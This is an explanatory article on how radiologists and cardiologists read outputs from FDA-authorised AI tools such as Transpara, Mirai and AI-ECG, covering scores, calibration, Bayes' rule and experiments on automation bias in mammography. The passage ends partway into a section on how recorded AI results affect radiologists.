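# How radiologists and cardiologists interpret AI outputs, and what follows when they misunderstand them

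## What AI tools show the reader and what there is to understand

Radiologists are physicians who diagnose disease from images such as X-rays, mammograms (X-rays of the breast), CT and MRI scans, and ultrasound. Cardiologists treat heart disease and also spend much of their time interpreting tests, chiefly the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and the echocardiogram, an ultrasound film of the beating heart. In this work, both now use machine-learning software, which developers train on many past images or tracings instead of writing rules for it. The software displays an output, such as a number, a box or a sentence, and the physician decides what to make of it and signs the report.

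The reader is the clinician who interprets the scan or tracing and signs the result, and who that is depends on the test. A technologist takes the mammogram, chest X-ray or CT scan, and a radiologist reads it, usually without meeting the patient. In many European screening programmes two radiologists read every mammogram, while in the United States usually only one does. A sonographer records the echocardiogram and often makes the first measurements, and a cardiologist reviews them and signs. An emergency doctor may act on an ECG within minutes, and a cardiologist may confirm the formal reading hours later.

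ECG readers have worked with a computer's draft interpretation for decades. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz (2026), in *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, describe a common routine in which a rule-based program interprets the tracing and a clinician then "overreads" it. They cite a 2025 study in which the automatic interpretation was wrong for 39% of tracings. That figure depends heavily on which tracings the researchers chose, but it is reason enough to treat the printed interpretation as a suggestion.

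Machine-learning tools are newer, and their number is growing fast. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before they go on sale and keeps a public register of those that use AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations in the register's 4 September 2026 version. Radiology accounted for 1,230 (76%) and cardiovascular medicine for 154 (just under 10%). The FDA granted 18 authorisations in 2016 and 335 in 2025.

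These figures count new versions of a product separately. When Alshahrani merged the versions, 1,195 devices remained. About a quarter of the authorisations cover scanners and other imaging machines with built-in AI, and the reader may never see a separate output from it. The FDA lists each device under the specialty of the panel that reviewed it, which may not be the user's specialty. Ligence Heart, a program for measuring echocardiograms, is listed under radiology, so 154 understates the number of devices available to cardiologists. The FDA also warns that its list is incomplete, and an authorisation does not show that any hospital uses the product.

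### The kinds of output

Transpara, a Dutch program for screening mammograms, marks groups of calcium specks and soft-tissue lesions that may be cancer and gives each a suspicion score from 1 to 100, according to the FDA's clearance document (2024). It also gives the whole examination a score from 1 to 10 or a label of low, intermediate or elevated. Companies other than the manufacturer build the display into the workstation, so radiologists at two hospitals with the same software may see rather different screens.

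A flag gives the reader less information. Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage analyses CT scans of the lung arteries and flags those with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a clot that can kill within hours. Under the FDA's definition of this class of software, as reproduced by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, the software notifies clinicians that an urgent scan is waiting, but does not mark a location on the original image or remove any scan from the queue. A similar tool for free gas in the abdomen sends a notification with compressed, unannotated preview pictures. According to Innolitics, its labelling reads "Not for diagnostic use."

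*How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations and found that automatic measurement was the most common use of AI. The standard example in cardiology is the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. The software traces the inner wall of the ventricle when it is fullest and when it is emptiest, estimates the two volumes, and divides the difference by the larger one. With 120 ml at the fullest point and 72 ml at the emptiest, the ejection fraction is (120 − 72) / 120, or 40%, the threshold below which cardiologists usually call it reduced. If the second tracing runs slightly inside the true wall and gives 62 ml, the result is 48%, and the patient appears to be above the threshold. But the cardiologist can see the tracing on the image and redraw it.

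That safeguard disappears when software estimates the risk of a disease that no human can see in the test. Several products do this with AI-ECG, the machine-learning analysis of the electrocardiogram. Anumana's low-ejection-fraction algorithm, which the FDA cleared in July 2025, analyzes an ordinary ECG and flags that the ejection fraction may be low, though an ECG contains no image of the ventricle. Viz HCM uses the same kind of tracing to detect signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle. The FDA cleared another such product, Tempus ECG-PH, on 21 August 2026, according to the FDA letter posted on Innolitics's site (2026).

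Some products add a heatmap, a coloured overlay meant to show which parts of the input influenced the output. Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a South Korean program for chest X-rays, can colour the suspicious part of the lung in addition to showing its scores. Readers can easily mistake a heatmap for a marked region because the two look much alike, but only a marked region means that the software has reported a finding at that spot.

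Finally, some tools draft text. According to Innolitics' *Cardiology AI*, Corvair Monza, a 2026 product from AliveCor, generates a first reading of a resting ECG for a clinician to review. Other programs draft radiology reports. In August 2026 the FDA was still asking the public how it should assess generative devices.

### When the reader sees the output

*Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement of five radiology societies, names four modes of use: first reader, concurrent reader, second reader and triage. Depending on the mode, the reader sees the AI output before, while or after forming their own judgement.

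In one workflow, the radiologist opens the mammogram with the AI's boxes and scores already showing, or can call them up at any point, and forms an opinion with them in view. This is the quickest way to work, but it leaves no record of what the radiologist would have concluded alone.

In another workflow, the radiologist first reads the image unaided and reaches a conclusion, then opens the AI output and decides whether to change anything. This takes longer, but it makes the software's influence visible, at least when the radiologist has written down the first conclusion. That makes it useful for experiments as well as for clinics.

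When hospitals use AI only to sort the queue, its output is supposed to change only when each scan is read. A scan with a suspected clot moves up the worklist so that a radiologist opens it sooner, and other scans wait a little longer. In practice, the output can also affect how the radiologist reads the scan, because a flag shows that the software marked the scan as suspicious, and the radiologist can infer from a missing flag that it did not.

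The FDA cleared Transpara as a "concurrent" aid, but the clearance document allows users to consult it before, during or after reading the images themselves. Results from an experiment that fixed one order may therefore not apply to hospitals that use another.

Brady and colleagues report that most installations send the AI output only to the PACS, the system where a hospital stores and displays its images. Referring doctors can then see the output too, even if they know nothing about the tool's accuracy, and radiologists usually cannot correct it there. Brady and colleagues also cite evidence that this arrangement makes radiologists more likely to follow the software when it is wrong.

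### Four things a reader may not understand

A reader may not understand which question the tool answers, what its number means, what in the image or tracing produced that number, or when the tool fails. A reader can understand one of these without understanding the others. For example, a cardiologist may know how often an AI-ECG alert is right but not which feature of the tracing triggered it.

Several tools may analyse the same image but assess different things. Transpara's scores concern cancer in the breast now. Allix5, which the FDA authorised in May 2025, uses a mammogram to estimate a woman's risk of developing breast cancer over the next five years. A high Transpara score is a reason to look more closely at a particular spot, while a high Allix5 result can come from a mammogram that shows no sign of cancer.

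The absence of an alert is easier to misread than an alert. If BriefCase-Triage does not flag a clot, the scan may still show a tumour, because the clot algorithm does not test for tumours. Viz HCM is not intended to rule out even the disease it looks for, hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, according to Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2380*, a page on the FDA's rule for this class of device. A cardiologist who rules out the disease because of a clear result is therefore misreading the tool. A positive result can also mislead readers about the next step. The FDA defines the purpose of software that estimates the likelihood of coronary artery disease as referral or further diagnostic testing, rather than diagnosis.

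**What the number means.** Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test calls positive. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it calls negative. When a test produces a score, someone has to choose the threshold at which a case counts as positive. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, because the test catches more disease and also flags more healthy people. The FDA's document on Transpara gives the software's performance on ordinary two-dimensional mammograms, without a radiologist, at three thresholds. The last two columns below follow by arithmetic.

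| Threshold | Specificity | Sensitivity | Called positive, per 1,000 women without cancer | Missed, per 1,000 women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive mode | 70% | 97.4% | 300 | 26 |
| Specific mode | 80% | 95.2% | 200 | 48 |
| Elevated risk | 97% | 80.8% | 30 | 192 |

The tool therefore flags healthy women one-tenth as often at the top threshold as in sensitive mode. A radiologist who doesn't know which threshold is in use cannot judge how strongly a mark suggests disease.

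Prevalence, the share of the people examined who have the disease, strongly affects the false discovery rate (the share of positive calls that are wrong) and the false omission rate (the share of negative calls that miss disease). Sensitivity and specificity leave prevalence out, so they aren't enough to work out either rate. Cancer was present in 1,350 of the 10,207 examinations in Transpara's test set, about 13%, but in ordinary screening the share is well below 1%.

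The device description supports reading a higher score only as more suspicion of cancer. A radiologist could also understandably mistake a region score of 80 for an 80% chance of cancer, because the FDA's document describes the scores as "indicating the likelihood that cancer is present". A stated probability is calibrated if it matches how often the disease is actually present, and a maker has to demonstrate this separately.

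Older computer-aided detection used features that engineers defined by hand, such as a lesion's shape, size or texture. Deep learning, the method behind most current tools, learns its own features from the training data, and Brady and colleagues note that readers may have little or no insight into how it arrives at a result. This matters most when the reader and the software disagree. In Knowable Magazine, the radiologist and journal editor Charles Kahn asks, "Is that really an abnormality, or am I missing something?" The image alone may not answer that question.

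AI outputs differ in how easily the reader can check them. A cardiologist can check an ejection fraction against the traced heart wall. An AI-ECG alert for a low ejection fraction offers nothing comparable, so the only real check is to order an echocardiogram. Even a plain score may reflect images other than the one on the screen. The current version of Transpara, for example, compares a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, if it has them, and adjusts the suspicious regions accordingly.

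Some failures have a known cause. Viz HCM, for example, is not for patients with pacemakers. In Knowable Magazine, Nina Kottler, a radiologist and co-author of the five societies' statement, gives the example of a tool that will be wrong on 30% of scans if the patient moved in the scanner. An average accuracy figure doesn't show this. A radiologist who knows about the movement problem can discount the output on a blurred scan and rely on it elsewhere, which is more useful than a general caution.

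Other failures occur when the setting changes. Brady and colleagues warn that error rates may shift when the scanner's manufacturer, the scanning protocol or the mix of patients differs from those in the tests. They describe a software update to a breast-screening product that substantially changed the proportion of women recalled for further examination until users reset the threshold. Readers could no longer rely on what they had learned about the old version. In April 2026, the FDA refused to exempt several types of radiology AI from review before sale, citing variable performance and the risk of false results among its reasons, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

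Brady and colleagues say hospitals should consider not only how often an AI tool errs, but also how likely someone is to notice and correct each kind of error, and what happens to the patient if nobody does. By that standard, a badly traced ventricle is fairly benign because the cardiologist can see the tracing on the screen. A missing alert on an ECG that looks normal is more dangerous because nobody has a reason to look again.

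### Too much weight and too little

Poor understanding can lead a reader to rely on an AI tool too much or too little. Automation bias is following a machine's advice despite evidence that should have led the reader to reject it. A radiologist may accept a false mark, for example, or let a visible tumour pass because the software marked nothing. Brady and colleagues suspect that fatigue and short staffing make this bias worse. Automation neglect is giving the advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. Its causes include disliking machines, seeing a few obvious false alarms, and not knowing how good the tool is.

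Kottler proposes detecting both over-reliance and under-reliance by counting how often radiologists agree with a tool. Suppose the tool is right in 95 cases out of 100. A radiologist who accepts its output 99 times has accepted at least four of the five errors. One who accepts it only 80 times has rejected at least 15 correct results. Any department could keep this count with little effort, but it cannot show which errors the radiologist should have caught and which nobody could have seen in the image.

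## What a score means and how far it should move a diagnosis

A reader needs to know how much an AI output should change the probability of disease. Readers can rarely tell this from the number on the screen, because it is usually not a probability.

Transpara scores each mammography examination from 1 to 10, and the scale is meant to place about 10% of examinations on each score, according to *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*. A woman with a 10 is therefore in roughly the most suspicious tenth of those screened. Since fewer than one screened woman in a hundred has cancer, most women with a 10 don't have it.

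In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran Transpara 2.1 on 117,709 past examinations from the Norwegian screening programme, of which 12,605 scored 10 out of 10. Radiologists had detected cancer at screening in 689 of these (5.5%). Another 89 were followed by a cancer diagnosis within two years, bringing the share to 6.2%. A radiologist who takes a score of 10 to mean that cancer is nearly certain therefore overestimates its probability about sixteenfold.

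### Ranking patients and stating their risk

A score discriminates well if patients with the disease tend to score higher than patients without it. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, as Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) explain in *ESR Essentials*, a guide to performance measures for radiologists. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Transpara 2.1 reached an AUC of 0.976 for the cancers that the Norwegian radiologists had detected.

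The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by ten would turn a stated risk of 60% into 6% but leave the AUC unchanged, so calibration needs its own test. Klontzas and colleagues point to the Brier score, which takes the gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none), squares it and averages the results. For a healthy patient, a stated risk of 0.9 adds 0.81 to the sum, while a stated risk of 0.1 adds 0.01. The Brier score also improves when the ranking improves, so a chart of stated against observed risk checks calibration more directly.

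A tool can also be well calibrated overall and still rank patients badly. Mirai, an open-source model, estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer from her mammogram. In *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk*, a study of 3,110 women in Mexico, the number of cancers was 0.99 times the number Mirai predicted. But the AUC was only 0.63, so the model was poor at identifying which women would get cancer. A program that gave every woman the average risk would match the total just as well and have an AUC of 0.5.

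Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking radiology AI benchmarks*, criticize most public tests of radiology AI for measuring discrimination but ignoring calibration. They warn that overconfident false positives encourage automation bias, and underconfident results lead clinicians to do unnecessary checks or stop using the tool.

A probability of cancer also needs a stated time period. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) examined how radiologists had originally read a large set of Swedish mammograms. The radiologists had caught 93% of the cancers found within one year, but only 54% of those found within three. A 2% risk within one year therefore means something different from a 2% risk within three years, and a reader can't tell which one a score refers to unless the period is given.

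### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule combines the probability of disease before a test with the accuracy of the test to give the probability afterwards. For a positive result:

probability of disease = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose that 0.7% of the women in a screening programme have cancer, and that an AI tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Of 10,000 women, 70 have cancer, and the tool flags 63 of them. It also flags 993 of the 9,930 healthy women. About 6% of the 1,056 flagged women have cancer, so the false discovery rate (FDR) is 94%. Among the 8,944 women without a flag, 7 have cancer, so the false omission rate (FOR) is 0.08%.

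People who hear "90% accurate" often expect nine out of ten positives to be correct, which would be true if half the women had cancer. Klontzas and colleagues note that studies for regulatory approval commonly have a prevalence of about 50%, because this lets researchers use fewer cases. A radiologist who judges a tool's positives by such a study will trust them far too much in screening.

The same calculation is easier in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is the sensitivity divided by the share of healthy people who test positive. Here it is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. The reader multiplies the odds before the test by this ratio to get the odds after it. A prevalence of 0.7% means odds of 7 to 993. Multiplying by 9 gives 63 to 993, which is again a probability of about 6%.

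By the figures in the FDA's clearance document for Transpara, a positive result in sensitive mode multiplies the odds of cancer by 3.2, and an "elevated" result multiplies them by 27. At a prevalence of 0.7%, those results raise the chance of cancer to about 2% and 16%. In the maker's test set, where 13% of the examinations showed cancer, an elevated result would have been right about 80% of the time.

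### Six limits of a bare score

Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Is a score enough?*, give six reasons why a score on its own is hard to use:

- Vendors use different scales. MammoScreen scores mammograms from 1 to 10, while iCAD's program gives percentages. A radiologist may meet several scales in a day, or even for one patient.
- A software update can change what a score means, and the radiologist may not know that an update took place.
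- Two radiologists may act differently on the same score. One may want a biopsy at 2 and the other only at 3.
- A single radiologist's understanding of the scores changes with experience, while the software may be changing too.
- Radiologists usually don't know how the scores are distributed among their own patients, so they cannot tell whether a 3 out of 5 is common or rare.
- Colours can mislead. Red does not mean danger in every culture, and about 8% of men of European descent are red-green colour-blind.

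Bernstein and colleagues illustrate most of these with invented cases, but other researchers have since measured two of them.

Software updates can change the score a mammogram receives. Larsen and colleagues ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara on the same mammograms. Of 737 cancers that radiologists had detected at screening, 58 rose to a score of 10 and 11 fell from 10 to a lower score. One four-millimetre tumour went from 5 to 10. The number of examinations with a score of 2 nearly doubled, from 5,930 to 10,684. Yet the share of examinations scored 10 that had a screen-detected cancer barely changed, from 5.4% to 5.5%, so a 10 meant much the same on average. Comparing a woman's score with her previous one can mislead, because a rise from 5 to 10 may come from new software and not from a new lesion.

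The distribution of scores can also depend on the X-ray machine. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026), Blum, Morant and colleagues ran iCAD's ProFound AI, which scores each examination from 0 to 100, on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. Cancers that radiologists had detected had a median score of 75 on Siemens machines and 28 on Philips machines. With the same threshold of 23 for all machines, the software failed to flag 2 of 62 such cancers on Siemens images and 12 of 33 on Philips images.

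Blum and colleagues' counts imply that about 2.4% of women who scored 23 or more on Siemens machines had cancer, compared with 8% on Philips machines. The Philips figure is rough because it rests on only 23 flagged cancers. An iCAD executive told the researchers that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which they suspect explains the difference. Neither the programme nor its radiologists had known about the difference beforehand.

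Correcting this requires local data for each combination of product and machine, because Philips scores are not always too low. Schurz and colleagues tested three AI systems on images from Philips and GE machines, and the Philips scores were higher. When they set the thresholds on Philips images and applied them to GE images, the systems detected 13% to 33% fewer cancers. Thresholds set on GE images raised the false-positive rate on Philips images by 63% to 442%.

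### Showing the error rates beside the score

Bernstein and colleagues propose a local correction. A hospital would run the software on its own past examinations and calculate the false discovery rate (FDR) and false omission rate (FOR), using each score in turn as the threshold. The workstation would show a new patient's score alongside the two rates for that score.

*A universal translator for AI scores* (Chung, Bernstein and colleagues, 2025) reports error rates for an open-source breast cancer program on 130,712 screening mammograms, 907 of them (0.69%) with cancer. As the score needed to flag a mammogram rose from the low end of the range to the high end, the share of flagged mammograms without cancer (the false discovery rate, or FDR) fell from 99.27% to 60.98%, and the share of unflagged mammograms with cancer (the false omission rate, or FOR) rose from 0.03% to 0.65%.

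At the lowest threshold, the program labels almost everyone positive. The FDR of 99.27% is nearly the same as the share of healthy women in the whole group, so a positive result barely changes the estimated chance of cancer. A negative result is much more useful, because it lowers that chance from 69 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. At the highest threshold, a positive result is the more useful one. About 39% of the women above it have cancer, some 56 times the average, while a woman below it is nearly as likely to have cancer as the average woman in the group. A reader given only the score can't see these differences, or that cancer is still less likely than not even when the score is at the top of the range.

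An AI tool's FDR of 98% is fairly compared with the FDR of radiologists' own recalls, because most alarms are false when a disease is as rare as breast cancer is among screened women. Without that comparison, a radiologist or juror could take the 98% as proof that the tool is useless. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) analysed 114,229 screening mammograms from one US institution. Radiologists working without AI triage had recalled 9,892 women, and 92.8% of them had no cancer diagnosis within a year.

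One weakness of the proposal is that the FDR at a score of 0.20 describes everyone who scored 0.20 or higher, while the reader wants to know about a patient who scored near 0.20. In the 2026 data, 2.2% of the women with a Mirai score above 0.20 had cancer. Among those between 0.20 and 0.25, 54 of 6,099 (0.9%) had cancer, barely above the overall rate of 0.76%. The rate was 2.4% for women between 0.50 and 0.60, compared with 5.8% for everyone above 0.50. A radiologist who applied the threshold figure to a patient just above the threshold would overestimate her risk by more than a factor of two.

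The cancer rate within a narrow band of scores would answer the reader's question better. But narrow bands contain few cancers, so estimates from a single hospital would be unstable. Only 137 of the 114,229 examinations scored above 0.85.

We don't yet know whether either kind of figure helps radiologists. In *Is a score enough?*, Bernstein and colleagues proposed their remedy as a hypothesis and described how to test it. Radiologists would read the same images with the same AI scores twice, about 30 days apart, once with the error rates and once without. They predicted that radiologists would agree more closely and make fewer false positives when they saw the error rates. Nobody appears to have published such a study yet. The 2026 paper instead uses the error rates to estimate how many cancers a hospital would miss if software removed low-scoring mammograms from the queue.

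A hospital can also use the score openly as a rank. Chung, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, set a Mirai threshold to flag the top tenth of women at an urban US hospital, so that some of them could have their mammograms read at once. It flagged 525 of 4,145 women, or 12.7%. Screening found cancer in 17 of those 525 (3.2%) and in 8 of the other 3,620 (0.2%), so "high risk" meant about a one in thirty chance of cancer being found. Hospitals need to check ranks locally too. In an earlier project that the researchers cite, a threshold meant to flag 14% of women flagged 29%.

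### When the reader and the AI respond to the same features

A radiologist who has already looked at the image starts from her own estimate of the chance of cancer rather than from the prevalence. Suppose her estimate is 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. The AI then gives a positive result with a likelihood ratio of 9. Multiplying her odds by that ratio gives 9 to 9, or a 50% chance of cancer.

That answer is right only if the two opinions are independent once the patient's true condition is fixed. Among healthy women, for instance, the AI would have to raise false alarms equally often whether or not the radiologist was suspicious. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the alternative, conditional dependence, in which two tests agree more or less often than they would by chance. If the dependence is positive, the second test has both a higher sensitivity and a higher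 false-positive rate among people whom the first test called positive. The higher false-positive rate makes a second positive result weaker evidence of disease. For example, a benign scar that looks like a tumour to the radiologist may well look like one to the software.

Among 1,000 women whom the radiologist gives a 10% chance of cancer, 100 have it. An AI with 90% sensitivity and specificity, whose errors are independent of the radiologist's, flags 90 of those 100 and 90 of the 900 healthy women, so a flag raises the probability of cancer to 50%. But if the AI responds to the same features as the radiologist, it might flag 96 of the 100 cancers and 288 of the 900 healthy women, because these images already look suspicious. The likelihood ratio, given the radiologist's own view, is then 0.96 / 0.32, or 3. Of the 384 flagged women, 96 have cancer, so the correct estimate is 25%. Raising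 it to 50% would count the shared evidence twice.

The 2026 data include both Mirai's score and the radiologist's decision, which makes it possible to check for this in practice. The table gives the share of women diagnosed with cancer within a year.

| Radiologist's decision | Mirai score above 0.20 | Mirai score 0.20 or below |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 575 of 3,948 (14.6%) | 141 of 5,944 (2.4%) |
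| Not recalled | 66 of 25,061 (0.26%) | 82 of 79,276 (0.10%) |

Across all the women, a score above 0.20 has a likelihood ratio of 3.0. The ratio is 2.2 among recalled women and 1.9 among the others. A recalled woman has a 7.2% chance of cancer before her score is known. A score above 0.20 raises this to 14.6%, but applying the overall ratio would give 18.8%. The overall ratio therefore double counts some evidence, though less than in the invented example. The ratio might be smaller still if we also knew how suspicious the radiologist was, which a yes-or-no recall decision doesn't record.

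The bottom row also shows how much the radiologist's own reading matters. A woman with a high Mirai score has a 2.2% chance of cancer overall, but only a 0.26% chance if the radiologist saw no reason to recall her. The 0.26% is probably somewhat too low, because women who were not recalled had no further tests and some of their cancers may have surfaced after the year ended.

Radiologists and software make some different mistakes. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026) covers 3,902 emergency examinations for bleeding inside the skull, 176 of them with a confirmed bleed. The AI tools flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed. A second radiologist found 16 of those, and only software detected the other eight. However, the researchers did not review the 3,517 examinations that both radiologists and all three tools had called negative.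 Any bleed that all of them missed was not counted, so the study understates how often radiologists and software miss the same bleeds.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out the consequences mathematically. It defines the AI's value as an aid by how much the best possible decisions improve when the AI's information is added to the human's. An AI that mostly repeats what the reader has already seen adds almost nothing, however accurate it is by itself. The extra information can do harm if the reader treats overlapping evidence as independent, but never if the reader combines the evidence correctly.

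In their model, a reader who makes this mistake still benefits from the AI when the overlap is small. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the reader's decisions worse, and only a strong one improves them. With heavy overlap, it is always better to leave the decision to the reader alone or, once the AI is good enough, to the AI alone. These results follow from the model's assumptions rather than from observations of clinicians, though *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists did neglect the dependence.

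Testing the software alone cannot give the ratio a reader needs, because it leaves out the reader's own opinion. A hospital could estimate that ratio if its radiologists wrote down a first impression before opening the AI output. The analysis would have to account for that order, because accuracy figures from tests done in sequence are generally biased otherwise, according to *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*. Without such an estimate, a reader can at least ask what the software may have detected that she had not. If it marks a lump that already worried her, the mark should change her estimate less than the software's published accuracy suggests. An AI-ECG alert on a tracing that looks normal probably overlaps less with what the cardiologist already knows, so a ratio closer to the full one may apply.

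## Experiments in which the AI gives wrong advice

Bayes' rule gives how much an AI output should change a reader's estimate. Researchers need experiments to measure how much a wrong output actually changes it, because ordinary practice rarely shows this. The software errs on a small share of scans, nobody knows at the time which ones, and a cancer that both the radiologist and the software missed may not be discovered for two years.

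Researchers collect old scans whose correct readings they know from biopsies or years of follow-up, and arrange for some of the AI advice to be wrong. Some researchers write the advice themselves and pass it off as the output of a new program, which gives them full control over the errors. Others run a real product and select cases that it got wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of categories for reporting suspicion of cancer in breast imaging. The category helps doctors decide what happens next, such as a biopsy or a return to routine screening. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that the researchers had made up and presented as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system,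 and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

| Readers | AI suggestion correct | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, inexperienced radiologists correctly read two or three of the 12 mammograms for which the AI gave wrong advice, and very experienced radiologists correctly read five or six.

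The fall in accuracy from about 80% to 20% overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions had probably raised the first figure. For example, a radiologist who gets 65% right alone might reach 80% with correct suggestions and drop to 20% with wrong ones. The wrong suggestions would then account for only 45 of the 60 points. The comparison includes no unaided readings, so the real split is unknown.

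Inexperienced readers were more likely than the others to follow the AI when it suggested a rating that was too high, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*. They were also less confident in their own ratings, and readers who doubt their own ratings have less reason to reject the AI's.

### When the software misses a cancer

In July 2026 a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham published *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) in the journal *Radiology*. Ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted the same 60 mammograms twice, first unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI program from Lunit. The program marked every region that it scored at 10 or more out of 100. Cameras tracked the readers' eyes.

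Forty of the women had cancer, which the program had marked in 26 and missed in 14. It had also falsely marked 14 of the 20 healthy women's cases. The researchers deliberately chose this mixture, in which the program was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases.

For the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it, or about ten cancers found compared with five or six. For the 14 healthy women whose mammograms the software had falsely marked, median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, or from about three women correctly cleared to five or six.

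The software's misses made the readers worse, while its false alarms seem to have made them better. This is partly because a reader can look at a marked spot and decide that it is harmless, but has nothing to check when a mark is missing. That explains why the false marks did little harm, but not why readers recalled fewer healthy women than before.

The readers' own judgments without AI probably explain the rest. Without AI, they wrongly called about four in five of these healthy women suspicious, so the images must have looked worrying even without the software's marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these cases. Six of the ten readers marked a false abnormality when they read it alone. When the program then displayed three marks, two scored 35 out of 100 and one scored 10, only two readers still marked anything. A reader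 could reasonably take a score of 35 as a sign of mild suspicion, and an unmarked area as safer still. If readers recall fewer women whenever the software gives low scores or no marks, that would explain both results, because they would spare some healthy women a recall and also miss some cancers that the software missed.

An earlier Swedish experiment with software from the same company supports this interpretation. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used 758 screening mammograms, half of them from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists shared the work of reading each mammogram twice and agreeing on which women to recall. They did this first without AI, then with it at least six weeks later. With AI, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%.

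In the individual readings, the radiologists changed 168 decisions from positive to negative and only six from negative to positive. Of the changes to negative, 111 concerned healthy women and 57 concerned women with cancer. In 161 of the 168, the radiologist had first chosen the middle grade of suspicion. The researchers had set the software's threshold to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening, and they concluded that the software moved the readers towards its own balance of sensitivity and specificity.

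False alarms can mislead inexperienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans. On scans where the AI marked a harmless vessel, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. The Nottingham readers were also experienced, which may be another reason false marks did not mislead them.

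Eye tracking gives some evidence of why readers missed the cancers. On the cancers that the software missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) a second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. On mammograms of healthy women with false marks, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that correct AI output did not change the readers' gaze. That makes it less likely that readers moved faster only because they had seen the images before. The researchers conclude that readers searched less when the software had not highlighted the right area.

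Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, writes that the eye tracking "explained the mechanism". That seems too strong, because the number of fixations fell by about 6% while sensitivity fell by nearly half. A fixation rate also cannot show whether a reader never looked at the tumour or looked at it and dismissed it. Searching the whole image before opening the AI output should help a reader who would otherwise never look at the tumour, but it will help less if she sees the tumour and dismisses it because the software didn't flag it.

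Similar changes in gaze can be useful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI, and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. According to Technology Networks' *AI support improves accuracy in breast cancer screening*, the experiment involved 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms, half of them from women with breast cancer. Looking less at the rest of the breast saves effort when the software marks the right place, but it can lead radiologists to miss a cancer the software has not marked.

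Chen's team recommends that manufacturers set their thresholds to minimise missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks. They also warn against adding marks, because the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. These recommendations conflict, because the simplest way to miss fewer cancers with a given program is to lower the threshold, which puts more marks on the screen.

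### When the AI result stays on file

A radiologist who overrules the software may also wonder who will read the record later. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues tested whether this concern affects how radiologists read X-rays in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023). Radiologists at one US site read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer.

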